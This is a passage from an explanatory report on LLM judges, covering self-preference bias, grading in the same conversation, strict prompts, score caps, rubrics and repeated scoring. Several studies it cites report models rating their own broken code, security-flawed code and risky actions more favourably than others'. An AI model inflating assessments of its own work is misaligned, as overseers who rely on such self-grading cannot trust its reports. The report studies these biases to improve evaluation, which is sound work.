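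That is good evidence against a universal bias, but not against bias in individual models. An analysis that kept all ten judges and allowed the bias to differ between them also had a non-significant average, but the standard deviation of the biases was 0.41 to 0.63 points, depending on the criterion. An average near zero can therefore hide some models that favour themselves and others that do the opposite.

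The best evidence that some self-preference is real comes from newer models and stricter controls. To check whether strong models' mistakes are simply harder to spot, Pombal and colleagues also grouped the LiveCodeBench programs by how accurately the 12 judges had graded them and recalculated the ratios within each group. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three groups that were harder to grade. It fell to zero in the easiest group, which contains few failures by strong models. By contrast, OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B showed little self-preference on the hardest programs, where its ratio was 1.13, compared with 5.97 overall.

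They also ran a comparison close to Roytburg's on HealthBench, where judges check medical advice against criteria written by doctors. On criteria that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 was 46% more likely to credit its own answer by mistake. A majority vote of five models determined the correct grades, which is less reliable than a unit test. Still, difficult questions are unlikely to explain the gap, because both models failed the same criteria.

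Comparisons with human preferences also suggest that judges favour related models. For *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human preferences on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages and compared them with the choices of 12 judges. They examined 12 pairings of a judge with a response-writing model from its own family. In nine of these, the judge favoured the related model by 5.2 to 11.0 points, relative to human annotators and unrelated judges. The bias was largest for overall quality and naturalness, and smallest for safety. Judges didn't always favour related models. GPT-4o-mini, for example, favoured its own responses by 10 points but was biased against GPT-4's by 7.

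These studies suggest that early work overstated self-preference, especially for weak judges on hard questions, but that some capable models are biased toward their own answers.

### Models that mark themselves down

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested whether models prefer their own answers to others of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers out of 10. Answers within a quarter of a point of each other counted as equal. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, seeing each pair in both orders, and Yang and colleagues counted how often it chose its own both times. From this they subtracted how often it chose a given answer both times when neither was its own.

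By this measure, eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three showed little preference either way. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured itself most, choosing its own answer both times in 74% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured others most, choosing its own answer both times in 19% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 42%.

Some of the results in between are hard to interpret. Llama 3.2 3B chose its own answer both times in only 0.7% of pairs, and its baseline was also 0.7%. It seems to have chosen almost entirely by position, so its score near zero isn't a sign of fairness. The method also relies on the two scoring models to judge when answers are equal in quality. If they underrate something that LongCat does well, some of LongCat's apparent bias is justified.

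In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same split in a specialist task. Five models explained which kinds of merchant are risky for a payment network, then scored their own and each other's explanations out of 10. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored their own work 0.33 and 0.31 points below the average of the other judges, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 scored theirs 0.77 and 0.71 points above it.

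A model that scores more harshly than its peers may still be accurate. Twenty-six payments experts scored the same explanations, and the models' scores were on average 0.46 points higher than theirs. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to the experts, so these two may have been roughly accurate while the others were generous. But each model contributed only one set of five short explanations, and a difference in scores alone can't show whether a model is modest about its own answers or severe with all answers, as the example of GPT-5.6 Terra shows.

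The same model can also underrate its own answers on one task and favor them on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marks itself down in both of these studies, and its ratio on HealthBench was 0.93, close to neutral. On LiveCodeBench its ratio was 1.78, so it passed its own failing code much more readily than other models' failing code. It is therefore unsafe to apply a correction for self-preference from one task to another, or to assume that a model needs one at all.

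### Possible causes

**Familiar text.** Wataoka and colleagues' explanation depends on perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a text. A language model reads text in small units called tokens and gives each one a probability based on what came before. If the *n* tokens of a text have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model. If every token had a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. A model generates text by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity under that model. If judges give higher scores to low-perplexity text in general, they will favour their own answers even without recognising them as their own.

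Pombal and colleagues tested whether familiarity explains self-preference in nine open models by comparing answers of similar perplexity. Among the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity for each judge, the ratio on LiveCodeBench was still 1.48. It should have been close to 1 if familiarity fully explained the self-preference. On HealthBench the ratio was 1.03, but the nine judges showed little self-preference there even before answers were matched by perplexity. The other quarters contain too few of the judges' own answers to support firm conclusions.

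Chae and colleagues also cite their blind experiment as evidence against this explanation, because a model's own selections should have been familiar to it. This evidence is weaker because every selection consisted of the same ready-made sentences, and a familiar choice of ingredients may not make the text much less surprising.

Pombal and colleagues also asked each open model whether it had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 when a judge correctly recognised its own answer and 0.72 when it failed to. This fits the idea that recognition causes favouritism, but doesn't prove it. A judge might be more likely to claim code that it already rates as correct. It might also favour a certain style, both when writing and when grading.

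Judges tend to prefer long answers. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges chose the longer response 65% of the time, compared with 60% for humans. But if all judges prefer length equally, this can't produce self-preference when they score the same answer, because each gives it the same advantage. Length can contribute to self-preference only if a judge rewards it more in its own answers or more than other judges do. The evidence is mixed. Longer answers were associated with less self-preference on Ansari's clinical questions but more in simulated consultations with patients. Pombal and colleagues also found more self-preference on longer answers, and suggest that these are harder to check.

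In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues paired one of a judge's own selections with another model's that the judge had rated about equally when blind. They then told the judge, sometimes falsely, that each was either "your own selection" or the work of another language model. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale compared with the "other" label, and it made no difference who had really made the selection. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. For six of them, the "own" label raised scores above the blind level and the "other" label lowered them below it.

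In a follow-up, labelling research proposals as the model's own raised their ratings for novelty and overall quality but slightly lowered those for feasibility.

Naming the models has had less consistent effects. Hiding names reduced the biases in Wang's payments study by about a quarter. In Ansari's medical study, revealing them slightly reduced self-preference, from 1.24 places to 1.15. One possible reason is that a model may not recognize its own name. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) found in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* that GPT-4o strongly associated "GPT" with positive words on its public website, but not through the programming interface, where it wasn't told what it was. When they told it that it was ChatGPT, the preference returned, and when they told it that it was Gemini, it preferred Gemini. These tests mostly measured word association rather than grading, but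 they suggest that a label such as "Claude Opus 5" may affect a judge less than "your own".

### Grading an answer in the same conversation

A model can also infer from the layout of the conversation that a response is its own. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025) describes tests of ten models on 4,500 samples, including ethical dilemmas, factual questions and computer tasks. After the experimenters forced them to click a phishing link, the models rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged the same action in isolation.

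*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect in more detail. Models wrote fixes for real software problems and rated the correctness of those fixes in three formats. In the first, the fix appeared in a new conversation as something the user had supplied. In the second, the model wrote the fix in one reply and rated it in the next. In the third, it did both in a single reply. Unit tests showed which fixes worked.

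The format affected how well the ratings separated working fixes from broken ones, as well as how strict they were. Khullar and colleagues measured this separation with AUROC, the probability that a working fix gets a higher rating than a broken one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect judge and 0.5 for guessing.

| Where GPT-5 rated its own code | AUROC |
|---|---|
| In a new conversation | 0.99 |
| In the next reply | 0.92 |
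| In the same reply | 0.89 |

AUROC fell because GPT-5 raised its ratings of broken fixes more than its ratings of working ones. Subtracting a constant from every score wouldn't correct this. In another test, a malicious comment induced a model to write code with a security flaw, and the layout made the same model five times as likely to approve that code when it acted as judge.

When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code in the two formats that implied Claude had written it, AUROC stayed at 0.99. Ordinary testing on another model's answers could therefore lead a developer to overestimate how well a grader will judge its own. The result also suggests that the bias depends on whether the model really wrote the code, not just on the format.

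Simply stating who wrote the code made little difference. A model's average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on a 10-point scale. The gap between this finding and Chae's experiment with labels may be small, although the two seem to contradict each other. Half a point is 5% of Khullar's scale, and Chae's 0.43 points is about 7% of the range from 1 to 7.

More reasoning doesn't reliably remove either form of bias. Khullar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before rating the security of its code. Roytburg and colleagues found that written reasoning reduced self-preference in some models and increased it in others. In Pombal's tests on IFEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5's grading accuracy rose from 84% to about 92% when its reasoning level was set explicitly, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to around 1.6.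 A larger share of its remaining mistakes were in its own favour.

The bias that comes from the conversation's layout is easier to avoid. Khullar and colleagues recommend copying the answer into a new conversation and grading it there. This takes somewhat more computation, because the model has to process the material again. They tested only short, simple exchanges, so it's unclear how large the benefit would be in a session where the model has worked on the same task for hours.

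## What strict instructions and capped scores do to the ratings

Telling a model to grade harshly, forbidding full marks and marking down the top scores can all lower the average, but they don't necessarily put the answers in a better order. Arithmetic shows that some of these methods can't improve the order and that one can make it worse. In experiments, strict prompts mostly change the level of the scores, with little clear effect on the ranking. Some have also made weaker models stop grading. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models grading work they didn't write.

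### Crowded scores

Designers use strict instructions and capped scores when ratings cluster at the top of the scale or in a narrow band below it. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026), four open models graded solutions to research-level mathematics problems on a scale of 1 to 10. OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models used most of the scale, but Alibaba's two Qwen3 models mostly gave scores near 10, even though five of the nine model-written solutions to each problem were wrong.

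In *SkillCenter*, Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to rate 114,565 short guides for AI agents from 1 to 5, and about 82.1% of the guides got exactly 4. About 67% of all pairs of guides (0.821²) therefore tie at 4, and the scores can't rank one guide in the pair above the other. Sha and colleagues regard this as score inflation, but without human ratings it's hard to rule out that most of the guides were about equally good.

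Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) compared models' scores with human scores in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*. They gave models 597 drawings of a clock face, which doctors use to screen for cognitive impairment, with about 100 drawings at each human score from 0 to 5. GPT-5 gave a 5 to only 22 of the 100 drawings that humans had scored 5, and to 26 of the 100 they had scored 4. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings they had scored 0. Adding five scored examples for each level to the prompt raised its accuracy from 22% to 52% on the best drawings, but only from 35% to 41% on the worst. A ban on full marks would be the wrong remedy here, because GPT-5 already gave too few.

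Sunkavalli found a similar squeeze in the Brazilian practice essays. On a 1000-point scale, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the essays an average of 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Part of this is a statistical artefact. Human scores contain errors, so the essays with the lowest human scores include some that had a harsh grader, and another grader would tend to score those higher. To get around this, Sunkavalli used four sets of English essays that two people had graded independently, sorting the essays by the first person's scores and comparing the judges' scores with the second person's. The squeeze remained in two sets, disappeared in the third and reversed in the fourth. It is real in some tasks, but the Brazilian figures probably exaggerate it.

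Squeezing scores into a narrower range doesn't have to change their order. Suppose four answers deserve 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a judge moves each score four-fifths of the way towards 8. The answers get 7.6, 7.8, 8 and 8.2, still in the right order. But if the judge has to give whole numbers, all four get 8. Even with decimals, random variation can hide a gap of 0.2 much more easily than a gap of 1.

Averaging many scores recovers some of what rounding loses. Son and colleagues averaged 64 gradings of each solution. The larger Qwen3 model's scores were the most crowded at the top of the scale, yet it gave a correct solution a higher average than a wrong one 69.5% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 69.0% and 71.4% for the two GPT-OSS models. But its top-ranked solution was correct only 63% of the time, compared with 72% and 67% for the GPT-OSS models. Crowding therefore seems to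 have done little harm to the ranking as a whole, but it may have made the top-ranked solution, which best-of-N selection uses, less reliable.

When a judge grades each answer repeatedly and gives most answers a 10 most of the time, two answers differ in how often each one gets a 10. Banning full marks would remove that information unless the judge's other scores replaced it.

A finer scale is another way to reduce ties. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate the sentiment or toxicity of about a thousand sentences on four different scales, then converted all the ratings to a scale of 1 to 7. The models' ratings differed from human ratings by an average of 0.44 points with the two finer scales (0 to 100, and 0 to 1 with decimals) and 0.55 with the two seven-step scales. One of the seven-step scales, −3 to 3, led models to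 overrate toxicity, which probably explains part of the difference.

### Lowering, capping and penalising scores

Suppose a model scores four answers 80, 94, 96 and 100. The table shows what happens when a program adjusts the scores in different ways.

| Adjustment | A | B | C | D | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 94 | 96 | 100 | – |
| Subtract 5 from every score | 75 | 89 | 91 | 95 | None |
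| Cap scores at 95 | 80 | 94 | 95 | 95 | C and D tie |
| Subtract 5 from scores above 95 | 80 | 94 | 91 | 95 | B overtakes C |

MCTSr's full-score suppression works like the last row.

The reversal follows a simple rule. If the program subtracts *c* from every score above a threshold, an answer with score *b* above the threshold falls behind an answer with score *a* at or below it whenever

*b* − *a* < *c*

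With a threshold of 95 and a deduction of 5, a score of 96 becomes 91 and ranks below original scores of 92 to 95. A score of 100 becomes 95 and ties with an original 95. Two scores on the same side of the threshold keep their order. If the model gives only whole numbers, a deduction of 1 or less can't reverse any order, but a deduction that small hardly matters on a scale from −100 to 100.

A designer who wants lower top scores without reversals could shrink the distance above the threshold instead:

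new score = 95 + ½ × (old score − 95)

This turns 96 into 95.5 and 100 into 97.5. Because it keeps every pair of scores in the same order, it can't help to choose between answers.

In principle, a reversal could be an improvement. If a model tends to give 96 or more when it has read an answer carelessly, and 92 to 95 when it has read closely and found a small flaw, then the lower scores are more trustworthy and should be preferred. A developer would need to check whether a particular model scores this way by testing it on answers of known correctness.

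The deduction also works against repeated scoring. If the program penalises each score before averaging, an answer's average falls by the deduction times the share of its scores above the threshold. Suppose one answer scores 100 six times in ten and 90 the rest of the time, while another scores 100 three times in ten and 90 the rest. Their averages are 96 and 93. Deducting 5 from each score of 100 lowers the averages to 93 and 91.5, which halves the gap, although the MCTSr team wanted to spread the scores out.

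The effect of banning scores of 100 in the prompt is harder to predict and has to be tested, because the ban doesn't specify which score to give instead. If the model gives 95 to every answer it would have scored 100, the ban works like a cap. If it looks harder for differences between those answers, the ban could improve their ranking.

### Pass marks, selection and search

Lowering every score equally does nothing to the ranking, but it can still improve pass/fail verdicts. Suppose a judge has scored 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones:

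| Score | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 10 |
| 9 | 30 | 20 |
| 8 | 20 | 30 |
| 7 or lower | 10 | 40 |

With a pass mark of 8, the judge accepts 90 of 100 right answers and 60 of 100 wrong ones, so its discrimination (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate) is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. If a stricter prompt lowers every score by one point, only the former 9s and 10s pass. The judge then accepts 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and its discrimination rises to 0.40. If scores drop by another point, it accepts 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and its discrimination falls back to 0.30.

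The judge ranks the answers in the same order throughout, so it hasn't become any better at telling them apart. The first version was too lenient for its pass mark, and the last was too severe. A strict instruction helps a judge that starts out too lenient and harms one that doesn't, so it can look good in one study and bad in another. A developer with some labelled answers could get the same benefit by moving the pass mark instead of changing the prompt.

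Best-of-N selection offers no such benefit, since the program keeps the highest-scoring answer whatever range the scores fall in. The adjustment matters only if it changes which answer comes first. A cap can turn a clear winner into a tie, and a deduction above a threshold can change the winner, as it would in the first table if the model had written only A, B and C.

Tree search depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order, because it adds the scores to the bonuses for rarely visited answers. Subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change which answer it chooses, but changing the gaps can. Suppose two answers have scores of 80 and 70, and bonuses of 5 and 12. Their totals are 85 and 82, so the search works on the first. If the judge narrows the scores to 76 and 74, the totals become 81 and 86, and the search works on the second, even though the scores are in the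 same order.

The level of the scores also matters if the search stops at a set score or treats scores above a fixed threshold differently. MCTSr does the latter by deducting points from scores above 95. If its harsh prompt keeps every score at or below 95, the deduction never applies.

### Judges told to be strict or lenient

*Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared strict, lenient and ordinary prompts. Six models graded 600 Korean essays and 700 summaries of English news articles on several criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. The strict prompts told the model to assume the work had flaws and give high scores only on clear evidence. The lenient ones told it to recognise strengths and give at least 3 unless something was obviously wrong. The table shows averages over the six models. The rank correlation measures how closely a model's ordering matches the human one, with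 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Prompt | Essays: average score | Essays: rank correlation | Summaries: average score | Summaries: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human graders | 3.49 | – | 4.29 | – |
| Ordinary | 3.35 | 0.504 | 3.94 | 0.458 |
| Strict | 2.73 | 0.499 | 3.67 | 0.447 |
| Lenient | 3.57 | 0.478 | 4.23 | 0.417 |

Under the strict prompts, scores averaged 0.754 points below the human graders' on the essays and 0.613 below on the summaries. Scores were already below the human graders' under the ordinary prompts, so the strict wording accounts for about 0.61 and 0.26 points of those gaps, respectively. The rank correlations changed little, and neither change was statistically significant.

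Song and colleagues describe the lenient prompt's effect as only about a tenth as large as the strict prompt's, which is true only if the effect is measured as distance from the human average. Compared with the ordinary prompt, the lenient prompt raised scores by about 0.23 and 0.29 points, so on the summaries it changed scores by roughly as much as the strict prompt did. The ordinary prompt for summaries already called the judge "strict and consistent", so a neutral prompt might have shown a larger effect of strictness and a smaller one of leniency.

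The lenient prompt gave the scores closest to the human ones, with a typical error of 0.58 points on the essays and 0.50 on the summaries, compared with 0.64 and 0.68 for the ordinary prompt. But it also had the lowest rank correlations of the three prompts, though the paper reports no significance test for that difference. A developer who wanted accurate averages would therefore choose the lenient prompt, but would probably choose the ordinary one to pick out the best essay.

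The size of the effect also depended on the model. On the essays, the strict prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's typical error from 0.52 to 1.20 points, but raised the error of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, only from 0.60 to 0.62.

Pairing a strict judge with a lenient one did not cancel out their biases when Song and colleagues tested it. Two copies of the same model, one in each role, read each other's scores and reasons and revised their own over several rounds. Their final scores were 0.59 and 0.45 points below the human average on the two tasks, while the midpoint between the separate strict and lenient results was about 0.33 points below it on both. The strict role therefore influenced the final scores more than the lenient one did. The rank correlations were 0.424 and 0.409, lower than the 0.451 and 0.447 from two neutral judges who held the same kind of discussion.

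### A strict prompt on two exams

Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, tested a harsher prompt on real exams. Seventeen open models graded 570 students' code for a computer-vision exam marked out of 35, and 1,038 students' answers to a machine-learning exam marked out of about 65. The researchers compared the models' marks with the average marks from two people who had graded every student. The ordinary prompt described the model as "a strict but fair teaching assistant". The strict version described it as "HARSH", instructed it to award the minimum defensible score for faulty or incomplete work, and added, "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

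On the vision exam, the strict prompt didn't improve any of the 17 models. It left 14 of them with an average error of at least 8 points, while the two human graders differed by only 2.61 on average. Two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B, gave practically every student zero. Scoring this severe also fails to discriminate between students, because they can't be ranked if they all have the same score.

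On the machine-learning exam, the same strict prompt made ten models worse and seven better. The effect seems to depend on how much a model overmarked with the ordinary prompt. With that prompt, 15 of the 17 models overmarked this exam. Excluding one model that stopped grading, the correlation between a model's average overmarking and the change in its error was −0.73, so the strict prompt tended to help more when a model had overmarked more. On the vision exam, no model had overmarked by more than 1.68 points, so the strict prompt had little excess to remove.

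Average error depends on both the overall level of the marks and the order in which they rank the students. As in the pass-mark example, the seven improved models may therefore have ranked the students no better than before. Habibullah and colleagues call such gains "calibration masquerading as robustness". They found the opposite problem in GPT-5.4, which had undermarked the vision exam by 4.45 points. A lenient prompt cut its error there from 4.69 to 2.69, but nearly doubled its error on the machine-learning exam, from 4.30 to 8.30.

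The two grading rules in the strict prompt caused most of the damage, and its tone caused very little. Replacing "HARSH" with "STRICT", "RIGOROUS" or even "FAIR" while keeping both rules changed five models' errors by only about 1 to 2 points. In a separate test on three models, the word "HARSH" without the rules changed the error by less than 2 points, but adding both rules raised it above 20. The ban on partial credit alone made two of the three stop grading.

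One possible reason is that the ban contradicted the marking scheme, which awarded partial credit item by item. In two runs that the team checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the submissions that scored zero had written comments listing the partial credit they had earned. The contradiction can't be the whole explanation, though, because removing that scheme made the results worse.

The strongest closed models graded more harshly under the strict prompt but didn't break down in this way. GPT-5.5's error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points on the vision exam and from 3.54 to 3.70 on the other exam. Claude Opus 5's error rose from 3.54 to 5.17 on the vision exam.

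MCTSr's prompt bans full marks rather than partial credit, so these results don't apply to it directly. But its instruction to deduct every possible point resembles the rule about minimum defensible scores. That rule alone raised Llama 3.1 8B's error to 23.45 out of 35, and MCTSr used the previous version of that model. Checking the spread of scores before relying on a harsh prompt would be sensible, especially with a small model.

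### Changes that don't mention harshness

A prompt can make a judge stricter even if it contains no instruction to be strict. In a second experiment, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models judge 600 answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many fields. The judges saw the correct answers, which makes the task much easier than grading without them, and they were right 96.5% of the time on average. A short prompt contained only a request for a verdict, while the most detailed one added principles, examples and a step-by-step procedure.

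The detailed prompt cut what Vaugrante and Hagendorff call leniency from 81.3% to 52.4%, with little change in accuracy. Leniency is the share of a judge's mistakes that consist of accepting a wrong answer. A judge with 96.5% accuracy makes only about 21 mistakes in 600 answers. At 81.3% leniency, about 17 of those are wrong answers accepted and 4 are right answers rejected. At 52.4%, the split is about 11 and 10. The drop of 29 percentage points therefore means each judge accepted roughly six fewer wrong answers and rejected roughly six more right ones. If half of the 600 answers were right, discrimination would be 0.93 with either prompt.

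That trade-off may still be worthwhile. Someone filtering answers for a medical handbook would rather reject six good ones than accept six bad ones. But the trade-off doesn't show that the detailed prompt made the judges better at recognising mistakes.

To test the ranking directly, Son and colleagues regraded the research-mathematics solutions with two other prompts, one asking for a score from 0 to 7 and one for a simple verdict on correctness. For the two GPT-OSS models, the rankings from any two of the three prompts correlated at 0.91 to 0.96. This is good evidence that some judges rank answers in much the same order however the request is worded. It is weaker evidence about harsh prompts, because none of the three was designed to be harsher than the others. The test also left out the Qwen3 models, whose scores clustered at 10, and it used averages of 64 gradings, which are much steadier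 than the one or two scores a typical system can practically produce.

Severity can also change unintentionally. When Sunkavalli reworded the grading instructions without changing their meaning, the judges' order from most lenient to most severe stayed nearly the same in Portuguese but changed considerably in English. With the same prompt, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered scores on the Portuguese essays by 133 points out of 1000. A fixed pass mark, or a deduction above 95, may therefore need resetting whenever the model or the wording changes.

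### When the model wrote the answer

None of these experiments was designed to test self-grading. GPT-OSS-120B wrote some of the solutions in the mathematics study and also served as a judge, but Son and colleagues don't report its scores for its own work separately. A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment in which a model graded its own answers with and without a harsh prompt or a ban on full marks, with all else equal, though one may exist.

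Self-grading may be harder to fix with a harsh prompt. Khullar and colleagues found that when GPT-5 rated its own code in the same conversation where it had written it, it raised its scores for broken code more than for working code. To correct this, a harsh prompt would have to lower the scores for broken code by more. An instruction to list every flaw might do so if it makes the model check steps it would otherwise have skipped.

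The closest test of how a prompt's wording affects self-review involves rewriting rather than scoring. In *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026), a model wrote programs for HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, and 95.1% of them worked. The model then reviewed its own code in a second call. When the prompt ordered a rewrite, the success rate fell to 66.5% because the model broke 51 programs. Without that order, the rate was 96.3%.

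An order to rewrite implies that something needs fixing, much as a strict grading prompt implies that the work has flaws, and this model revised its code even when the code was correct. A harsh grade does less direct damage because it leaves the answer unchanged. But if a system revises every answer that scores below a set mark, an overly harsh grader will send correct answers back for rewriting.

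## Rubrics, repeated scoring and pairwise comparison

Harsh prompts and caps mostly change the level of the scores. To rank answers better, a designer has to get more information out of the model by asking it narrower questions, asking the same question several times or showing it two answers at once. These methods can reduce errors from vague standards, random variation and ties. They don't give the model knowledge it lacks, so they help much less with mistakes it fails to detect when grading.

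### Splitting a grade into criteria

A rubric states in writing what a grade depends on. It can be a checklist or a description of what an answer must do to earn each score. Take the question "A shop raises the price of an £80 coat by 25%, then cuts the new price by 25%. What does the coat cost now?" The correct answer is £75, because the cut applies to the raised price of £100.

A holistic prompt asks only for a score from 1 to 10, so the model decides how much clarity and correctness should count. It might give a fluent wrong answer an 8. A checklist makes it consider each point separately:

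| Criterion | "£80, because the two changes cancel out." | "£75." |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a price in pounds | Yes | Yes |
| Is easy to follow | Yes | Yes |
| Explains the result | Yes | No |
| The price is 25% below the raised price | No | Yes |

The checklist exposes the error and applies the same standard to every answer. But both answers meet three of the four criteria, so counting the criteria met gives a right answer and a wrong one the same score. The designer would have to give the last criterion more weight or make it compulsory. The model also has to apply the criteria correctly. If it wrote "£80" by treating the changes as cancelling out, it may repeat that error when it fills in the checklist. Some judges also favour their own answers, even on criteria that a program can check.

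Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested whether more detailed rubrics help. Five open models graded three collections of student essays with two prompts. The short prompt gave only the scale and the names of any separate qualities to grade, while the long one added the full rubric. The table shows how closely the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed with the human scores. The measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no better than chance.

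| Essays | Scores per essay | Agreement, short prompt | Agreement, full rubric | Average gap from human scores, short prompt | Average gap, full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 1 | 0.533 | 0.601 | −0.39 | −0.05 |
| DREsS | 3 | 0.414 | 0.394 | −0.19 | −0.34 |
| ELLIPSE | 6 | 0.321 | 0.235 | −0.66 | −0.83 |

All five models did better with the full rubric when they gave one overall score, and worse with it when they scored three qualities. With six qualities, two models did worse, two did slightly better and one didn't change. Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several qualities interfere with each other. This is plausible, but the three collections also differ in their students and scoring standards, so the number of qualities may not be the cause.

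Kappa also falls when a judge lowers every score, even if the ranking stays the same. On ELLIPSE, agreement on cohesion fell from 0.566 to 0.412 with the full rubric, while the model's average went from 0.12 to 0.55 points below the human average. Some of the lost agreement may therefore come from harsher scoring, with little change in the ranking. On ASAP 2.0, the rubric helped spread out crowded scores, raising their standard deviation from 0.72 to 0.91, close to the human figure of 1.01.

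Even the order of the levels in a rubric can change a score. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five models score answers from 1 to 5, first with the levels described from lowest to highest and then in reverse. Depending on the model and test set, reversing the order changed 20% to 46% of the scores, usually by one point. Accuracy barely changed, however. GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.567 to 0.584 on one test set and from 0.553 to 0.575 on another.

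Adding a reference answer labelled as worth full marks changed between 35% and 49% of the scores and brought them closer to human scores than any other reference did. When the reference was labelled with a lower score, several models tended to give that score to the answers they were grading.

A full-mark reference is close to an answer key, which a model grading its own work usually doesn't have. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026), four open models graded answers to benchmark questions on a five-point scale, where 1 meant a clear falsehood and 5 a fully truthful answer. When the models had the key, their average score for right answers rose from 3.91 to 4.90, and their average for wrong answers fell from 2.32 to 1.60. The right answers were the benchmark's own, so a judge with the key only had to notice that they matched it. Still, clearly defining each score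 did not make up for not knowing the answer.

### Averaging several scores

A model that grades the same answer twice may give two different scores. One way to describe a score is

score = *q* + *b* + *e*

where *q* is the score the answer deserves, *b* is an error that the model makes every time it grades this answer, and *e* is a random error with standard deviation *σ*. If the random errors are independent, the average of *n* scores has a random error of *σ*/√*n*, but *b* stays the same. The typical total error (the root mean square) is

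√(*b*² + *σ*²/*n*)

With *σ* = 10 and *b* = 8, the formula gives 12.8 points for one score, 9.4 for four and 8.4 for sixteen. Repeating the scoring never brings it below 8. The formula applies to a plain average, not to MCTSr's mixture of mean and minimum, which tends to fall as scores accumulate.

The bias can distort the ranking when *b* differs between answers. For example, a right answer might deserve 80 and be graded without bias, while a wrong answer deserves 60 but averages 85 because the model tends to miss its error. If *σ* is 10 and the random errors follow a normal distribution, the right answer scores higher 36% of the time when each answer is scored once, but only 8% of the time when sixteen scores are averaged for each. The right answer ranks first only when random errors overcome the 5-point gap, and averaging makes those errors smaller.

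Repeated scores also have to vary to be useful. At a temperature of zero, a model chooses its most likely words, so it gives nearly the same score each time. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small judges repeated their own scores exactly 97.3% and 92.3% of the time. Averaging can't improve such scores much, however good or bad they are.

Changing the prompt between repeats might help more than reusing the same one. If listing the levels from 1 to 5 raises a score and listing them from 5 to 1 lowers it, averaging the two scores should cancel part of an error that would otherwise be the same every time. Li and colleagues list averaging and majority voting among the remedies that still need testing.

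### Agreement is not accuracy

When a model gives the same score every time, this shows only that its random error is small. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a judge marked and categorised passages in AI-generated stories for five African communities. Three runs of the judge overlapped well, with an average F1 of 0.78, where 1 means that two runs marked identical passages. Yet under strict matching with human labels, F1 was only 0.08 for Hausa and 0.07 for isiXhosa. The human labels are an imperfect standard, because the people who made them agreed with each other less than the judge agreed with itself, but the judge's consistency clearly wasn't evidence that its labels matched theirs.

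Larger studies have examined agreement between a model's answers rather than its grades. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from three GPT-4.1 models. Participants in a graduate course had collected the answers by asking each question 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, the full GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. Its most common answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with 52% of all cases, so high agreement was little reason to trust the answer.

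Agreement was more informative for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. In the same comparison, its most common answer was wrong in 48% of all cases but in 36% of cases with high agreement. Across all the models and both benchmarks, the rank correlation between agreement and correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59.

These models are now old, but newer ones also make consistent mistakes. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 several versions of each of 800 finance questions, with changes such as different wording or reordered options. The models were highly consistent in 60% of the cases they got wrong, and in 77.7% of those they gave the same wrong answer to every version.

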